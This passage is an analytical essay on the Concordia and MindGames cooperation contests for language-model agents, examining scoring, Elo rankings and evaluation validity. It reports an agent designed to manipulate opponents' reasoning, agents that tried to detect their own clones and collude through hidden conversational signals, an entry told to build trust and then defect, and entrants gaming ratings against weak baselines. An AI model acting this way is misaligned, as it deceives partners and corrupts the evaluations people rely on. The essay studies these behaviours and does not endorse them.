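Suppose five workers earn 10 a day each. If at least four of them strike today, everyone earns 30 tomorrow. Strikers earn nothing today. The table gives the agent's pay over the two days:

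| Group | Agent strikes | Agent works |
|---|---|---|
| One agent among four reliable strikers (visitor mode) | 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Four copies of the agent and one reliable striker (resident mode) | 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An agent that never strikes does badly in resident mode, because its copies also keep working and the strike fails. As a visitor, it earns more than an agent that joins the strike. That advantage depends on how many strikers the organizer requires. If all five workers must strike, a visitor who works earns only 20, and cooperating earns more in both modes.

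The organizers' taste also affected the partners, which they modelled on types such as the naive altruist, the stubborn bargainer and the person who cooperates only if others do. Some held-out partners were deliberately uncooperative. Smith and colleagues wanted agents to protect themselves from such partners, but they say the test scenarios contained many chances to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent could therefore earn a high return by making a deal that was good for both sides or by taking advantage of an altruist.

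At least one team built its agent, called peace_agent, to manipulate opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. The team describes this strategy as adversarial and calls the contest a zero-sum environment, which is the opposite of what the organizers intended.

Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' logs and rate traits such as fairness and empathy from 1 to 5. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn more. This is weak evidence that the winners were cooperative, because the model seems to give high ratings too readily to agents with a pleasant manner. In one haggling game, a seller says she paid two coins for each apple and then offers them for one and a quarter. The model praises her flexibility and calls the result pragmatic, but unless she was bluffing about what she paid, she lost money on every apple. In another game, the model says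 a character showed cooperative intent, although she failed to reach any deal.

### Fifteen entries above the baseline, or five

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst result theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the best. The score measures how good the result was, not how often agents cooperated. A perfect score may require concessions that a stubborn partner never makes, so nobody knows how much higher an ideal agent could have scored. Scores varied greatly, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9.

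The comparison with the organizers' baseline, called rational_agent, is easier to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results post, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 of the 25 entries beat the best baseline. The Elo table also places 15 entries above it, but Elo ranks entrants however small the gap between them. The 15th entry led the baseline by 3 points, which predicts a win in 50.4% of their comparisons. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five agents were clearly better than the baseline. Most of the others were indistinguishable from it or clearly worse.

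The margin of error on the average score is small, at 0.005, but the number of scenarios matters more for the ranking. If Concordia's scenarios separated agents about as well as the Good Judgment Project's questions separated forecasters, 14 scenarios would give a reliability of about two thirds. The reliability could well be lower, because the 14 scenarios come from five substrates and so are not independent.

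Before the contest, the organizers had tagged the scenarios with the skills they expected them to require. Five tags went with scores that were 10 to 20 percentage points lower:

- persuasion
- negotiation
- coordination
- following conventions
- discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means recognizing and punishing players who don't cooperate

Smith and colleagues take these lower scores as a sign that the contest tested the skills it was meant to test. But in their list of substrates, only Pub Coordination is tagged for coordination and only Reality Show for conventions, while persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling. The explanation for a low "coordination" score could simply be that it was hard to get near the theoretical maximum in the pub game, for whatever reason. To separate the skill from the game, the organizers would need several substrates that require coordination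 but have little else in common.

The differences between agents are more informative, since all agents faced the same scenarios. Persuasion was the main ability that set the top agents apart from the baseline, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting to the development scenarios, which is plausible after two months of daily scores. But the final also introduced uncooperative partners, which may explain some of the drop.

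### The leader that came last

In the final stage, the finalists played one another. Smith and colleagues' tables are a better guide to the finalists than their text. They write in some places that five entries advanced and in others that six did, but their tables show five plus the baseline, and the announcement of the results also names five teams. They also write that the eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, was never in the top five before the final, but their table ranks it fourth by Elo.

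| Agent | First-phase Elo (rank of these six) | Cross-play Elo (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (6) | 1459 (5) |

The squared differences in rank add up to 40, so Spearman's correlation is

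1 − 6 × 40 / (6 × 35) = −0.14.

Smith and colleagues also ranked the cross-play results with three voting methods. All three methods kept the same top three but moved in2ai_megamind up to fourth and put the baseline last. This raises the correlation with the first-phase Elo order to 0.26, in large part because the baseline then ranks last in both stages. Without the baseline, the correlation among the five entrants is −0.5 when cross-play is ranked by Elo and −0.3 when it is ranked by the voting methods.

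These correlations are weak evidence. If the five entrants had been ranked at random the second time, the correlation would be −0.5 or lower more than one time in five. The first-phase scores were also so close that their order hardly mattered. Only 26 points separated first place from fifth, so the leader should have beaten the fifth-placed agent only about 54% of the time.

The changes in rating are more interesting than the changes in rank. Ratings average 1500 in each stage, so they can't be compared directly, but each agent's lead over the baseline can:

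| Agent | Lead in the first phase | Lead in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 111 | −26 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 100 | 79 |
| super_agent | 89 | 17 |
| taehun_cgcal | 87 | 102 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 85 | 74 |

taehun_cgcal and two other agents did about as well as before. taehun_cgcal won mainly because in2ai_megamind and super_agent lost nearly all of their advantage. in2ai_megamind's expected win rate against the baseline fell from 65% to 46%. That drop looks too large to come only from nearly tied agents changing order, but the published ratings have no margins of error, so luck remains possible.

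The agents' designs suggest an explanation. According to its developers, in2ai_megamind looked at what had happened so far and picked the "expert" personality best suited to counter its opponents. Counters that work against the organizers' recognizable types may fail against other entrants' agents, which don't fit those types. The developers of super_agent adapted its strategy to each scenario. By contrast, taehun_cgcal looked for common ground with the others while keeping its own expected profit in mind, and hgyun_loss_aversion_agent scored each possible action for loss and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Both procedures could work the same way with any partner. This explanation fits the results, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits only five agents. A fair test would pair the same agents with partners written by a second group of organizers.

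The choice of finalists also depended on a small margin and on the ranking method. The sixth-placed entry, larg_best_option_agent, missed the final by 4 Elo points. If the organizers had used ranked pairs, another of their methods, to choose the five finalists, taehun_cgcal would have placed eighth and missed the final. An experimental method that compares individual runs without averaging them would have put taehun_cgcal 13th.

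Cross-play is in one way the better test of cooperation with strangers, because the organizers didn't write the partners. But there were few of these strangers, they all ran on Gemma 2 9B, and they had all reached the final by doing well with the organizers' partners. Sharing a model may have helped the agents understand each other, much as sharing a popular code base may have helped some teams in RoboCup's drop-in games.

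### What entrants learned from one another

Twenty of the teams answered a survey after the contest. They had watched the leaderboard closely and changed their agents in response to the ones that were doing well. Since they couldn't see the leaders' code, many tried to guess the strategies from the agents' names, and a few teams chose obscure names to prevent this.

Two final entries from different teams had "loss aversion" in their names. One finished fifth in the first phase and the other 18th. We can't tell from the ranking whether one team borrowed the idea from the other's name, but the results show that a name reveals little, because how a team carried out the idea mattered more than the idea itself.

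Some entrants also prepared for copies of their own agent, as the Melting Pot winners had. An agent called Secret AIgent tried to detect clones so that it could cooperate with them, and one called Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it found possible colluders. They came 20th and 23rd. The Melting Pot agents could signal with a beam, but a text agent would have to hide a signal in a conversation and rely on a small language model to recognize it. That may be why the approach didn't help, though these agents may also have been weak in other ways.

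According to the survey, changes to the evaluation model partway through the contest disrupted the baselines that teams had been measuring their progress against. A team whose score moved after such a change couldn't tell how much of the movement came from its own work. Fourteen of the teams also felt short of computing power, despite $33,000 in support from the organizers, and teams that can't run many games themselves depend more on the leaderboard.

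The survey's figures on skill are hard to believe. Self-rated experience with open-source code has a correlation of −0.95 with final rank, where a lower number is better. A correlation that strong would require both the self-ratings and the contest results to be almost free of random error. Oddly, experience with language models correlated with worse ranks. The figures come from only twenty volunteers rating their own abilities, which is too little evidence to draw conclusions from.

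### Does a small model from 2024 tell us about agents in 2026?

Much of what went wrong in Concordia probably came from Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues report that some agents lost track of their goals, and entrants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. Current models are far more capable, so the average score of 0.426 is almost no guide to what an agent could achieve today.

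The ranking of the entries may not carry over to other models either, because the same code can help one model and hurt another. At MindGames, a later contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, one team added a memory and deduction module to an eight-billion-parameter model that played a bluffing game (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026, *MINDGAMES*). The model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger one, it won 45% of its games with the same design. A second team also found that memory made its untrained small model worse. Some of Concordia's low-ranked designs may have been too demanding for Gemma.

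Researchers can check this by running all 25 entries on several current models and seeing which designs stay near the top. Smith and colleagues have released the agents' code and the exact version of the software. The check will still take some work, because the contest used Concordia 1.8.9 and the next major version changed how users build agents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*.

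The 2026 teamwork tests by Wu and colleagues showed that a stronger model doesn't remove the dependence on partners. The doubts about Concordia's scoring don't depend on Gemma either. In the strike example, a smarter agent would notice sooner that a lone visitor earns more by working.

### MindGames and the top-scorer rule

MindGames was much larger than Concordia, with 944 agents from 76 teams. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* gives its aim as testing and advancing the cooperative intelligence of language-model agents. Entrants could train their own models, and one division allowed commercial models such as GPT-5. There were four games:

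- Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields
- Codenames, a word game for two teams of two
- Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles for six players
- a three-player version of the IPD

The last is closest to Concordia. In each of five rounds, the players exchange messages and then choose, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect. Players earn points from each pairing according to Axelrod's payoffs. At the end, everyone who has or ties for the highest total gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1.

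| What happens over five rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A defects against both others in the last round | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| A always defects, and B and C cooperate only with each other | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, A gains 4 points and turns a shared win into a sole one, which a rating system normally values more. B and C fall from +1 to −1. In Axelrod's tournaments, 27 points would have been nearly as good as 30, but here it only matters whether anyone has more. So a player who expects a last-round defection has a strong reason to defect first.

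The results suggest that players rarely, if ever, cooperated to the end. In the division for small models, five entries filled 906 seats, enough for exactly 302 three-player games, and their published win rates imply a total of 302 wins. With one winner per game, apparently none of these games ended in the three-way tie that full cooperation produces.

The team In2AI won 97.9% of its games in this division. RLGaming, another team, trained a model that tended to always defect and won 1.9% of its games, which fits the last row of the table. In the open division, RLGaming instructed its GPT-5 entry to build trust first and defect later.

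Wang and colleagues describe the rankings from this game as among the easiest to interpret, because no game broke off over an invalid move. That is true for judging who wins, but the ranking doesn't measure cooperation. The software also replaced every invalid move with "cooperate", so an agent that garbled its answer looked generous. The organizers have published the messages and moves from all 29,571 games, so someone could still count how often each agent kept its promises.

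### A familiar team at the top

In2AI's three members had also built in2ai_megamind for Concordia. At MindGames they came first in both divisions of the track that combined Blotto, Codenames and the IPD, using a model with eight billion parameters that they had trained by reinforcement learning. In the open division, they finished ahead of RLGaming's GPT-5 entry. The averages below match the two teams' final scores:

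| Entry | Blotto | IPD | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 44.5 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 |
| RLGaming (GPT-5) | 46.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

It is impressive that such a small model kept up with GPT-5, but the lead of 0.9 is smaller than its margin of error and comes entirely from the IPD. In2AI also had many versions in the open division, including seven of the ten highest-rated agents in Blotto, which gave the team several chances at a lucky rating.

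This success is consistent with megamind's last place in Concordia's final. The developers had built megamind to counter its opponents, and MindGames mostly rewarded beating opponents. A team's skill can also carry over from one contest to the next even when a particular agent's advantage doesn't, as with the developers of forecasting bots. However, the MindGames result is an example from only one team.

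RLGaming found that training had overfit its Blotto player, which had learned to beat particular opponents' troop allocations. In2AI tried to avoid this by training against an outside model with several personalities, including aggressive and cooperative ones, and later against a mix of leading commercial models.

### Safeguards, and what they missed

The MindGames organizers learned from their own first stage, a public ladder that ran from July to October 2025. They had kept weak baseline agents online so that entrants always had someone to play, and some entrants inflated their ratings by beating these baselines over and over. For the final, the organizers made several changes:

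- They froze the qualifying entries and reset all ratings.
- They required at least 30 games in each game, or 50 in Secret Mafia.
- They fixed the baselines' ratings and mostly matched entrants with one another.

These precautions are sensible, and the first two would have suited Concordia as well as MindGames, but they couldn't help with broken games. In Secret Mafia, the top small-model entry made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error counted as a forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to 12 in a normal game. Wang and colleagues conclude that this ranking mostly reflects which agents survived others' mistakes, and they recommend reporting clean games separately.

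Failures of competence are easy to miss in a test of cooperation. If a partner breaks a promise because its language model lost track of it, an agent that expected the worst seems to have judged well. The same agent might do badly with partners competent enough to keep their word. Concordia's game master could smooth over an agent's muddled reply, which kept the story going but would have made such failures harder to count.

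The organizers saved a small set of strong, reliable entries as permanent opponents for later comparisons. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes, so agents from different years face the same test. Blotto, Codenames and the IPD have just three of these opponents, and Secret Mafia has four. The opponents are also public, so entrants could tune their agents to them, as RoboCup teams soon did when they had a standard opponent to practise against.
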